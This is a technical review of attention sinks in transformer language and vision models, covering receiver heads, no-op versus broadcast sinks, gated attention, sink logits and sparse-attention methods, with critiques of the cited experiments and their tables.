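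They also compared ways of shrinking the model by half. OATS, a method that preserves simple shared structure in the weight matrices, kept sinks that two other methods lost. All three versions did about equally well on multiple-choice questions without solved examples, but the OATS version did increasingly better as the prompt included more examples. This would make sense if tags helped separate one example from the next. But the three methods change weights throughout the model, so the comparison can't show whether the tags caused the improvement.

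Zhang and colleagues limit their account to sinks on later tokens. For the first token, they accept earlier explanations that it acts as a constant bias or lets a head switch off. Their account is therefore compatible with the causal mask.

### Sentences that attract attention in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, and some of their heads repeatedly attend to a few of those steps. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote for ten mathematics problems. The model has 48 layers of 40 heads each, and its solutions averaged 144 sentences.

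For each head, they averaged the attention weights between the tokens of every pair of sentences. A sentence's vertical-attention score is the mean attention it gets from sentences at least four places later. They then computed the kurtosis of each head's scores, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is high when a few sentences score much higher than the rest. If one sentence in 100 has a high score and the other 99 all have the same lower score, the kurtosis is about 98. With ten high-scoring sentences it is about 8, and with 50 it is 1.

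Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis "receiver heads". Multiplying all the scores by the same number does not change their kurtosis, so a receiver head can give most of its attention to nearby text, as long as the rest is concentrated on a few sentences further back.

Heads that ranked high on one half of the problems tended to rank high on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67. Receiver heads were more common in later layers, but this was not true of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the second model tested.

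The 16 strongest receiver heads tended to favor the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their scores. The figure for randomly chosen heads was 0.45, so much of the agreement is not specific to receiver heads. Some of the agreement may reflect the sentences' positions. A later sentence has more earlier sentences to compete with for attention, which lowers its score, but it is closer on average to the sentences that follow it, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge both effects and correct for them only by leaving out the nearest sentences.

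To test whether receiver heads matter, they ablated them and compared the result with ablating the same number of other heads in the same layers. They used 32 problems and 16 attempts at each. The intact model was right 64.1% of the time:

| Heads ablated (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 512 heads removed, the gap of almost ten points was statistically significant (p = 0.02). Receiver heads thus seem to matter somewhat more than others, but the difference is clear only after removing more than a quarter of all heads, which badly damages the model anyway. Removing a head also removes everything it does, including its attention to nearby text.

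These heads attended most to sentences that stated plans, expressed doubt or checked earlier work, and little to calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it wrote that it could convert the number to decimal first. This sentence greatly increased its chance of reaching the right answer, 19.

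Bogdan and colleagues found that a sentence's attention score only weakly predicts its effect on later sentences. To measure this effect, they generated 100 continuations from before and after each sentence and compared those in which the model had written something different. Across the 20 solutions, the average rank correlation between attention score and effect was 0.22. When they instead blocked all attention to a sentence and measured the change in later predictions, the correlation was 0.19.

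These experiments test whether later tokens read from a sentence, but not whether the sentence has collected information from earlier text. A plan such as "convert to decimal first" is useful for its own content, even if its tokens have gathered nothing from earlier sentences. To show that they do gather information, an experimenter would have to block their attention to earlier sentences while leaving the words in place. Bogdan and colleagues call the heavily attended sentences "broadcasting", but they did not test whether later tokens all receive the same update from them.

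A follow-up suggests that different models single out similar sentences. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, had R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write out solutions and trained Llama-3.2-3B on them. Each model then scored the sentences in 128 solutions with its own receiver heads:

| | Mathematics: rank correlation | Mathematics: overlap of top five | General questions: rank correlation | General questions: overlap of top five |
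|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| After training | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The overlap is the number of sentences in both top-five lists divided by the number in at least one. Most of the overlap was there before training, so it probably comes from features of the text that attract attention in both models, or from position. Hartman and colleagues instead conclude that the smaller model inherits the larger one's anchors.

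They also found that deleting such sentences makes the solutions less useful for training another model, which could help companies protect their models from being copied. Their method deletes expressions of doubt, plans and checks first, and uses attention scores only to choose among sentences of the same type. The result suggests that these types of sentence are useful for training, but it is little evidence that attention scores identify the most useful ones.

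## How can an idle stripe be told from one that carries information?

A vertical stripe can belong to a head that does almost nothing, or to one that gives many tokens the same substantial update. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) call these no-op and broadcast sinks and distinguish them by their value vectors. A no-op sink has a value vector close to zero, while a broadcast sink has one of ordinary length and adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to it.

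Idle and informative stripes look the same in an attention map. Su and colleagues exclude informative tokens from their definition of a sink, but their detection formula depends only on how much attention a token receives, so it would also select broadcast sinks.

### How short must an idle sink's value vector be?

Suppose a group of tokens each give position s at least 1 − ε of their attention, and the head's output at each of them has length at most δ. If V_max is the length of the head's longest value vector, Fesser and colleagues prove that

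‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + εV_max) / (1 − ε)

where ‖v_s‖ is the length of the sink's value vector. The proof is short. The other tokens share at most ε of the attention, so together they add a vector no longer than εV_max. They can therefore cancel only that much of the sink's contribution, which has length at least (1 − ε)‖v_s‖.

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and V_max = 1, the limit is 0.15 / 0.9, or about 0.17. So if a head gives the sink 90% of its attention and still outputs almost nothing, the sink's value vector must be at most about a sixth as long as the head's longest value vector.

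The limit weakens quickly as attention to the sink falls. With ε = 0.5, the limit is 1.1, which is longer than the longest value vector, so it rules nothing out. A sink that receives half of the attention could have a long value vector that the other tokens' value vectors cancel.

### Value length and stable rank

A short value vector indicates a no-op sink. To identify a broadcast sink, Fesser and colleagues also check whether the updates point in the same direction. They stack a head's updates to all tokens as the rows of a matrix U and compute its stable rank from the singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on, starting with the largest:

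sr(U) = (σ_1² + σ_2² + …) / σ_1²

The stable rank is 1 if all the updates lie along one line, and k if their squared length is spread evenly over k perpendicular directions.

For example, suppose two tokens each give a sink 0.9 of their attention. One gives the remaining 0.1 to a token with value (1, 0), and the other gives it to a token with value (0, 1). The table shows three heads with this same map and different sink values:

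| Sink's value vector | Its length | Update to one token | Update to the other | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.10, 0) | (0, 0.10) | 2.00 |
| (0.12, 0.16) | 0.2 | (0.21, 0.14) | (0.11, 0.24) | 1.08 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.64, 0.72) | (0.54, 0.82) | 1.01 |

The top row is a no-op sink and the bottom row is a broadcast sink. The middle row shows why stable rank is not enough on its own. Stable rank measures only how the updates are spread over directions, so even a fairly short sink value can bring it close to 1. Checking whether the sink contributes much also requires the value length, which Kobayashi and colleagues had already used in BERT. If it does, a low stable rank shows that the tokens receive a shared update.

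A shared update does not necessarily make tokens more alike. Adding exactly the same vector to every token leaves the differences between them unchanged.

### Two tasks that need different sinks

Fesser and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 32 random vectors. In the no-op task, a single head had to leave some tokens unchanged and turn the others into zero vectors. The sequence also had a fixed token in its first position. Tokens that should stay unchanged gave the fixed token 99.29% of their attention, while the others gave it 1.22%. The fixed token's value vector had length 0.063 after multiplication by W_O, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens.

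In a variant of this task, sinks formed fastest when about half of the tokens needed no update. They also formed when the head only had to shrink its update, not reduce it to exactly zero.

The models trained on the broadcast task had two layers with one head each. Every token had to add a rotated copy of one source token. The source was chosen by its content, so its position varied between sequences. In one trained model, the source's value vector was about as long as the other tokens' value vectors, and the broadcasting layer's updates had a stable rank of about 1.

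In another model, both layers gave the source more than 90% of their attention. The researchers changed the sink's value vector while keeping the attention map of that layer fixed, or removed attention to the sink and rescaled the remaining weights. The table gives the mean squared error on each task:

| Change to the sink | No-op task | Broadcast task, layer 1 | Broadcast task, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
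| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Set its value to zero | 0.019 | 4.365 | 3.073 |
| Use the sink's value from another sequence | 0.019 | 0.102 | 1.949 |
| Use an ordinary token's value from another sequence | 0.500 | 0.255 | 2.013 |
| Remove attention to it | 0.144 | 0.589 | 2.269 |

In the no-op task, zeroing the sink's value changes almost nothing, but replacing it with an ordinary value does a lot of damage. The heavy attention can therefore transmit a large update, and the head is idle only because the sink's value is so small. Swapping sink values between sequences is uninformative here because the first token is the same in every sequence.

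In the broadcast task, zeroing the value does more damage in layer 1, but the output gets its information about the source mainly from layer 2. A swap in layer 2 moved the outputs towards what they should be if the other sequence's source were broadcast, reducing their error relative to that target from 1.914 to 0.230. A swap in layer 1 reduced the error only to 1.868.

Using an ordinary token's value in layer 2 changed the outputs by about as much as the swap did, but raised the error relative to that target to 2.123. Zeroing thus shows that the model needs a value vector, and swapping tests whether that vector carries particular content.

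### Both kinds of sink in DINOv2-G

DINOv2-G is a large vision transformer whose tokens are small image patches plus a CLS token. Fesser and colleagues measured the value length and the stable rank of the update for every sink they detected in it, and found two clusters. In the early and middle layers, sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones. In deeper layers, their value vectors had ordinary lengths and their updates had a stable rank close to 1. CLIP Large, a vision model from OpenAI, also had both kinds of sink.

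The researchers then intervened on sinks in pretrained vision models and measured how much the final layer's patch vectors changed. For no-op sinks, it made little difference whether they set the sink's value to zero or replaced it with the head's average sink value or a sink value from another image. Inserting an ordinary token's value or removing attention to the sink had a much larger effect.

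For broadcast sinks, zeroing the sink's value or removing attention to the sink changed the final vectors substantially, so the model uses the shared update. Replacing the sink's value with the average sink value, or with one from another image, did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary token's value. The shared update was therefore largely the same for every image in the heads tested, which means a broadcast sink can matter to the model without carrying much information about the input.

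*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for registers, extra learned tokens that some vision models process with the image and discard at the end. One proposed role for registers is to gather information about the whole image. In four sizes of DINOv2, the study replaced every register's vector in every layer with its average over 10,000 images. Classification accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the models did not need image-specific information in the registers for this task.

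### What happens to sinks when the architecture changes?

Adding four registers to DINOv2-G did not remove either kind of sink. Most of the attention that had gone to sinks among the patches and CLS moved to the registers. Most of the sinks on registers had short value vectors, while a smaller group had value vectors of ordinary length and nearly rank-one updates.

Fesser and colleagues also trained vision transformers with gates, which multiply each head's output by learned factors between 0 and 1. A gate lets a head suppress its output without a no-op sink. Other models had a separate pathway that adds one weighted average of all tokens back to each token, and were trained with a penalty on shared updates from attention. In the broadcast task, adding the pathway without the penalty had left most of the sink in place.

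| Design | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% |
| Gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% |
| Pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% |
| Gates, pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% |

Fesser and colleagues conclude that gates remove no-op sinks but encourage broadcast ones. The design with the fewest broadcast sinks had the lowest accuracy, so removing sinks is not an improvement in itself. However, each design was trained only once, and the two designs with a pathway also used a different initial scaling of the layers.

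The counts depend on a fairly loose rule, which includes a head if at least 90% of tokens give the same token at least half of their attention. That token, the sink, is "no-op" if its value vector is at most 0.2 times the ordinary length and "broadcast" if it is at least 0.5 times. Under a stricter rule, which required every token to give the sink at least half of its attention, the standard model had only 0.02 no-op sinks per image, leaving almost none for gates to remove. The increase in broadcast sinks was still clear, from 0.02 to 1.56.

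These counts are based on value vectors measured before the gate acts, and they do not use stable rank. If the gate is nearly closed, a sink with an ordinary value vector still adds almost nothing to the head's output. Some of the additional "broadcast" sinks in gated models could therefore belong to idle heads. Measuring the head's output after the gate would show whether they do.

### Can the same test work in language models?

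All the pretrained models in this analysis process images, and their tokens can attend in both directions, so a sink in a deep layer could have gathered information from the whole image. But BOS in a GPT-style model has the same value vector in every text, so swapping that vector between texts would change nothing, and anything BOS broadcasts must be constant.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* found evidence of such a constant update in Llama 2 7B. On the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", attention concentrated on "Summer" and the first full stop, which together supplied nearly the same update to each token. The updates were also very similar across inputs.

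The study also replaced these tokens' massive activations with their averages over 100 texts, which left perplexity on Wikipedia text at 5.47. Setting them to zero made perplexity infinite. This resembles the result for broadcast sinks in vision models. However, the massive activations affect the sink's key as well as its value, so zeroing them also changes where heads attend. The damage therefore does not show that the model needs the sink's value vector.

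Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, changed the value vectors directly. They measure token j's contribution to the output o_i by how far its weighted value vector extends in the direction of that output:

c_ij = A_ij (‖v_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) cos(o_i, v_j)

Here v_j is the value vector after multiplication by W_O, and a negative contribution means the token opposes the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 8% of the variance in the first token's contributions, compared with 45% for later tokens.

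The first token's value vector was short, as expected under the no-op hypothesis, but it also pointed somewhat away from the other tokens' value vectors. Its average cosine with them was about −0.2, compared with about 0.2 among the others. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank this vector to zero in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily. They conclude that the sink actively suppresses information from other tokens.

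This result does not necessarily conflict with idleness. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a sink, and the values of the other tokens average to a vector of length 1. If the sink's value is zero, the output has length 0.1. If the sink's value has length 0.11 and points the opposite way, the output is almost exactly zero. A short, opposing value vector can therefore make a head more idle than a zero vector would, and removing it would let information from other tokens through. The opposition in Llama is much weaker, so it would cancel only part of the output.

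The intervention also changed all heads in 29 layers at once. Some of those heads may contain broadcast sinks, which could explain the rise in perplexity. Testing heads with short sink values separately from those with ordinary ones would help distinguish these explanations.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues scored heads in language models for inactivity, but none of their scores measures whether a head's updates share a direction, so the scores cannot separate broadcast heads from other active ones. The researchers also found that the typical length of value vectors varies greatly between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1 may be the longest in the first layer and the shortest in the last. A cutoff for short values must therefore be relative, like the ratio that Fesser and colleagues use.

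Zhang and colleagues found tags in Phi-3 Medium that look like broadcasts, but did not test them by swapping the sinks' value vectors. Tigges and colleagues swapped value vectors at commas and showed that these vectors carried sentiment, but they chose the commas for their role in the task, not for being attention sinks.

None of these studies combines value length, stable rank and separate zeroing and swapping tests on the same heads of a language model. Full stops and other delimiters that become sinks later in a text would be the most useful tokens to test this way, because their value vectors can vary with the preceding text.

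## What happens when models are built without the stripe or restricted to the usual shapes?

Engineers change attention mainly to save time and memory or to make training more stable, but these changes also work as experiments. If a stripe disappears once heads have another way to do nothing, the stripe was probably serving that purpose. If a model performs as well when it computes only stripes and diagonals, the rest of the attention map was unnecessary.

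### Dropping the first tokens

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, wanted models to run on endless text, such as a day-long conversation. The cache of keys and values grows with every token, and limiting it to the most recent tokens failed as soon as the first tokens left the cache. On a 65,000-token book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020.

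The softmax explains how dropping so few tokens can do so much damage. Suppose a token gives a share ε of its attention to the tokens that later leave the cache. Let w be the weighted average of their value vectors, and u the weighted average for the tokens that stay. The head's output is originally o = (1 − ε)u + εw. Without the dropped tokens, the softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to one and the output becomes u, so it changes by

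u − o = ε(u − w)

If an idle stripe takes 90% of a head's attention and its value vector is zero, removing it increases the head's output from 0.1u to u, where u is a mixture of recent text. The head should add almost nothing, but its output is now ten times too strong. If the stripe instead supplies a constant update, the model also loses that update. Losing either kind of stripe could cause the collapse, so the collapse shows that the model depends on the first tokens but doesn't show what they do.

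The content of the first four tokens hardly matters. When Xiao and colleagues replaced them with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60. Recomputing the recent text from scratch at every step also works, but it is slower. The earliest token in the window can then attend only to itself, so presumably it can become a sink too.

The next table shows perplexity on a collection of books when the cache holds different numbers of initial tokens. Its total size is 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others:

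| Model | None | One | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |

Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that one or two initial tokens are not enough holds only for Llama-2-7B. The other three models recover fully with one. Falcon and Pythia also degrade much less than the other two when they lose all their initial tokens, so models differ in how heavily they depend on the sink.

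The resulting method, StreamingLLM, keeps four initial tokens and a window of recent ones, and numbers tokens by their position in the cache. Models using it processed 4 million tokens at a stable perplexity. Xiao and colleagues stress that this does not lengthen the text a model can use, since everything outside the cache is lost. Perplexity on books is a poor test of that loss, because access to more text barely improves the score. MPT-7B's perplexity rose from 14.12 to 14.99 when its cache grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens.

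### Giving heads a gate

A more direct test of the no-op hypothesis is to train a model whose heads can switch off without a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate:

o_i′ = o_i ⊙ σ(W_θ x_i)

Here x_i is the attending token's rescaled residual-stream vector, W_θ is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function, which returns numbers between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means that each dimension of the output has its own gate.

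They trained models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token, on 400 billion tokens. They also tried gates with various restrictions:

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79% |
| Separate for each dimension of each head | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82% |
| One number per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.05% |
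| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06% |
| Applied to the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.17% |
| The same for every token | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 | 59.02% |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05% |

Results from restricted gates strongly support the no-op hypothesis. A gate that can't go below 0.5 can't switch a head off, and the stripe stays almost as strong as without a gate. A gate with the same value for every token can't switch a head off for only some tokens, and a gate shared by all heads can't switch off one head while leaving another on. Both leave most of the stripe in place. A gate on the value vectors depends on the attended token, so it can't adjust to the attending token. The stripe nearly disappears only when each head can close its own gate for each token.

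Qiu and colleagues write that the shared gate and the value gate do not reduce attention to the first token, but their figures show a drop of about a third, much smaller than the drop with the full gate. They measured only the first token, so they would have missed a sink that had moved to another token. This is worth checking because gated vision transformers contained more sinks with value vectors of ordinary length.

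Removing the stripe is not the main reason predictions improved. The shared gate achieved 85% of the full gate's improvement in perplexity with a first-token share of 30.1%, and the gate that can't close achieved almost half with the stripe nearly intact. Extra parameters don't explain the improvement either. The full gate adds 201 million, but using the same number for more heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953, and the gate with one number per head adds just 1.6 million.

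Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate's position between W_V and W_O. Without a gate, these two matrices act as a single linear map, and anything nonlinear between them makes the head more flexible. In one variant without gates, they rescaled each head's output to a standard length, which lowered perplexity to 5.847. Because rescaling lengthens short outputs, it should make a no-op very difficult. Good predictions therefore don't seem to require heads that can individually keep their output near zero, although several heads could still cancel one another's updates.

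The stripe did little harm at the text lengths the models had trained on. Qiu and colleagues compared two models with 1.7 billion parameters on RULER, a collection of long-text tasks. At 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.77 and the ordinary one 79.50. They then stretched both models to 128,000 tokens by changing their RoPE frequencies, and at that length the gated model scored 58.82 and the ordinary one 31.65. They suggest that sinks adapt badly to the changed frequencies, but they did not test this separately.

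### Does the effect of gates hold at a million tokens?

Some recent models are advertised with context windows of a million tokens. One of them, Kimi K3, combines gated attention with layers of linear attention, which summarize the text so far in a fixed-size memory and have no attention map. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) consider such designs in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* They trained four kinds of model with about a million parameters each, not Kimi K3 itself, and tested them on at most 768 tokens, so they describe the question in their title as still open.

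Their gate lowered average attention to the first token from 31.6% to 26.1%, but the three training runs without a gate ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so the difference could easily be chance. The gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686. Qiu and colleagues found that the stripe also remained when they prevented a gate from closing, and that gate had a similar average value of 0.653. The small study is therefore no evidence that the stripe would remain with gates that have learned to close.

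Rizwan and colleagues also compared two training objectives. The first token received 31.6% of the attention when the model had to predict the next token at every position, and 4.9% when it only had to answer a question at the end. They conclude that the objective produces the sink. This would fit the no-op hypothesis, since a model trained only on the final answer has fewer positions where a head must avoid doing harm. But such a model also gets far less feedback from each text, and sinks appear only after a certain amount of training, so it may not have trained enough to develop one. Both versions answered only about a third of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for picking one of the candidate answers in the text at random.

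### Giving the softmax somewhere else to put its weight

Another design changes the softmax so that the weights on real tokens need not sum to one. As *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) recounts, Evan Miller proposed in 2023 to add 1 to the denominator. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models replace the 1 with a term that each head learns. If z_ij is the scaled score between tokens i and j, the weight becomes

A_ij = exp(z_ij) / (exp(s) + Σ_k exp(z_ik))

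The number s is called a sink logit, and s = 0 gives Miller's version. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), GPT-OSS discards the share of attention that goes to the sink logit and does not rescale the other weights. The sink logit thus acts as an extra token with a value vector of zero. It also remains available in windowed layers after the first token is outside the window.

Learning s makes a large difference in long texts. With 1,000 ordinary tokens, Miller's version gives the extra term half the weight only if the head lowers every score to about −6.9. A head that has learned s = 6.9 gets the same result with all scores at zero.

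Xiao and colleagues tested Miller's version in a model with 160 million parameters and compared it with an ordinary model and with one that had the same learned token at the start of every training text. The table gives perplexity with a cache of 1,024 tokens:

| Training | No initial tokens kept | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Miller's softmax | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
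| Learned first token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The model with Miller's softmax depended on its first tokens much more heavily than the ordinary model did. Giving heads a way to do nothing is evidently not enough if it is difficult to use. The model with a learned first token needed only that token, but the stripe remained, now in a fixed place.

A learned sink logit may not remove the stripe either, though measurements of GPT-OSS conflict. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw stripes in GPT-OSS and suggest, but do not test, that the model still needs the first token as a source of constant updates. A sink logit can't supply these because it has no value vector. If they are right, the remaining stripes are broadcast sinks, and the first token's value vector in those heads should have an ordinary length.

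In the small models of Gu and colleagues, adding a learned key with a zero value vector was enough to remove the first-token sinks, which is a reason for doubt. A learned key may work differently from a sink logit because its score depends on the query, so a head can raise the score for some tokens and lower it for others, whereas a sink logit is the same for every token.

The Chinese company MiniMax tested sink logits while designing an attention mechanism, using a pilot model with 10.5 billion parameters, about 1.5 billion of them active for each token (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *MiniMax Sparse Attention*). In some heads, the sink logit took most of the attention that would otherwise have gone to the first token, but in others it took little and the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity did not consistently improve, and the company left sink logits out of its final design.

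This split has at least two possible explanations. If both options let a head do nothing, training puts little pressure on a head to use one over the other, so different heads may settle on different ones. Or the heads that kept the first token may depend on its value vector, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose for GPT-OSS. Measuring the first token's value vector separately in the two groups of heads would help distinguish these explanations.

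### Computing only stripes, diagonals and blocks

Other engineers keep the ordinary softmax but compute only part of the map. Before a model can answer, it has to process the whole prompt, and the number of cells in a map grows with the square of the prompt's length. For a million tokens, this takes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model about 30 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MInference 1.0*, shortened the wait by sorting heads into three patterns:

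| Pattern | Cells that the head computes | How it finds them |
|---|---|---|
| A-shape | the columns of the first tokens and a band of recent tokens | the same for every text |
| Vertical-slash | selected columns and selected lines parallel to the main diagonal | estimated from the last 64 tokens |
| Block-sparse | selected square blocks | estimated from averages over 64 tokens |

Jiang and colleagues started from the observation that most of the attention lies in a few columns. In a Llama-3-8B map of a 128,000-token prompt, the 4,096 strongest columns held 96.8% of the attention. By the formula for dropped tokens, losing the other 3.2% changes the output, on average, by at most about 6% of the length of the longest value vector. But the strongest columns depend on the text. When the same 4,096 columns were applied to another prompt, they held only 83.7% of the attention.

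MInference therefore fixes each head's pattern type in advance, but for two of the three patterns it chooses the cells anew for each text. To assign a pattern, it runs the head on one reference text with full attention, then tries each pattern with several settings, such as different numbers of columns and diagonal lines, all adjusted to require about the same amount of computation. It picks the version whose output is closest to that of full attention. Because it compares outputs rather than attention maps, this step takes value vectors into account.

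For each new prompt, MInference first computes a vertical-slash head's attention from the last 64 tokens to all tokens. It adds up these weights along each column and each diagonal, selects the lines with the highest totals, and computes only those lines for the rest of the text. This relies on lines running through the whole map, so it can miss a column that only earlier tokens attend to. For a block-sparse head, MInference averages the queries and keys within blocks of 64 tokens, multiplies the averages, and keeps the blocks with the highest scores.

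In their setup, each token in an A-shape head attends to about 1,000 initial and 4,000 recent tokens. In a text of a million tokens, the head computes about 1% of the cells the causal mask leaves open. Jiang and colleagues report that the whole method cut the processing time for a million tokens from 30 minutes to 3. They also report that it matched or improved accuracy on tests such as RULER and InfiniteBench, whose texts average 214,000 tokens. *MMInference* (2025) later used the A-shape and vertical-slash patterns in models that process images and text, and added a grid pattern.

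### Letting the model choose what to compute

MInference works on models that have already learned full attention. Several newer designs instead learn to select tokens during training, and Lai and colleagues describe the main ones. Native Sparse Attention (2025) combines a compressed version of the distant text, selected blocks and a window of recent tokens. MoBA (2025) selects very large blocks, and DeepSeek's DSA (2025) selects individual tokens.

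MiniMax's own version divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. For each attending token, a small additional network scores the earlier blocks to select which ones each group of heads attends to. Each group attends to only 16 blocks, or 2,048 tokens, always including the block that contains the attending token. The network is trained to match the attention weights of the heads it serves.

Lai and colleagues trained a model with 109 billion parameters in this way and another with full attention, each on 3 trillion tokens:

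| Test | Full attention | Selected blocks |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 44.8 | 44.0 |
| RULER at 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 |

The differences are small, and some are positive and some negative, even though by the end of a 32,000-token text each token attends to at most about a sixteenth of it. At a million tokens, the method needs 28.4 times less computation for attention, and processing the prompt was 14.2 times faster.

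Early versions of the selector forced every head to include the first block and a wide band of recent tokens. When Lai and colleagues removed this rule, the selector still chose the first block and nearby ones, and scores for reasoning and code hardly changed. It also chose more distant stripes, which differed between groups of heads. The stripe and the local band therefore don't depend on a rule that builds them in, although the attending token's own block remained compulsory, which accounts for some of the local pattern. The selector copies the heads' own attention, so its choices don't independently confirm that these tokens are useful.

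Another experiment restricted the pilot model to the A-shape, so every token could attend only to the first block and a window of recent tokens. Each token attended to as many tokens in total as in the selective version. Perplexity on texts from agent tasks, such as fixing software, was higher than the selective version's throughout training, so a stripe and a local band are not enough for these texts. StreamingLLM did well with the same shape partly because predicting the next word of a book rarely requires distant text.

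### What preserved accuracy proves

If a model scores as well on a set of tests with part of its attention map missing, the missing weights weren't necessary for those tests. They may still matter on other texts. For example, Llama 2 has a head that it needs mainly for code.

Preserved accuracy is even weaker evidence about the weights that remain. MInference assigns every head one of three patterns, even when none of them fits the head well. The pattern also restricts only which cells of the attention matrix a head can use. Within those cells, the head still computes its weights from queries and keys, which can depend on the content of the text.

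Heads with different functions can produce the same pattern. An induction head on repeated text and a head that always attends a fixed distance back can both produce a diagonal line. MInference can find either line by adding up the attention of the last 64 tokens, and it computes both the same way, without any information about what causes them.

A model can depend on a vertical stripe that carries no information. Removing the stripe multiplies the influence of every other token, so a method that computes only part of the attention map must keep it even if the value vector at that position is zero.

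## Can a head's function be read from its attention map?

An attention map records exactly where one head attended on one text. To identify the head's function, a researcher also needs to know what the attended positions contained, why their keys matched the query, and whether the output depended on the attention weights. A function identified correctly on one text may not hold on others.

### Deep positions hold mixtures of words

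In later layers, the vector at each position mixes information from many tokens. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT-base with a method called Hidden Token Attribution. It uses gradients to estimate how strongly a small change in input token i would change the vector e_j at position j in a later layer:

c_ij = ‖∂e_j / ∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j / ∂x_k‖

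The contributions to each vector are scaled to add up to one. A token's median contribution to the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. If a head in layer 7 gives one position 0.9 of its attention, the token at that position supplies very roughly 0.9 × 14.4%, or 13%, of what the head reads.

In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) applied the method to individual heads, using 1,800 texts of at most 64 tokens. They compared each head's attention weights with the contributions of the vectors entering the head, and then with those of the original input tokens. The Pearson correlation with the vectors' contributions was above 0.7 in all but two of the 144 heads. The correlation with the original tokens' contributions was below 0.5 in most heads after four layers, and its median was below 0.25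 in the last four layers.

The contributions of the vectors entering the head closely match the attention weights partly because of how the method calculates them. If the attention weights stay fixed, a change in x_j changes the head's output at a rate of A_ij W_V. The size of this rate is A_ij times a constant that is the same for every j, so dividing by the total gives a contribution of exactly A_ij. The two can differ only because changing x_j also changes the weights. The method measures sensitivity to a change, not the length of the value vector, so even a sink with a value vector of zero can have a high score.

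A head's attention map can differ from how much each original token contributes. In BERT's early layers, heads attend mainly to earlier tokens, and in its later layers mainly to later ones. The contributions of the original tokens are spread much more evenly to both sides, because the later positions already contain information from earlier ones. The attention pattern in the later layers therefore doesn't show that they mainly gather information about what follows each word.

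Stripes and diagonals also fade when Pascual and colleagues plot these contributions instead of attention weights, although nearby words still tend to contribute most. Blocks, in which tokens attend within their own sentence, remain visible up to layer 4, which suggests that these layers mix information mainly within sentences.

For heads with a stripe on SEP, the contributions come from the whole text, and Pascual and colleagues conclude that SEP stores general context. But the contributions add up to one no matter how small the head's output is. A head with almost no output could show the same spread, so the result does not refute the no-op hypothesis.

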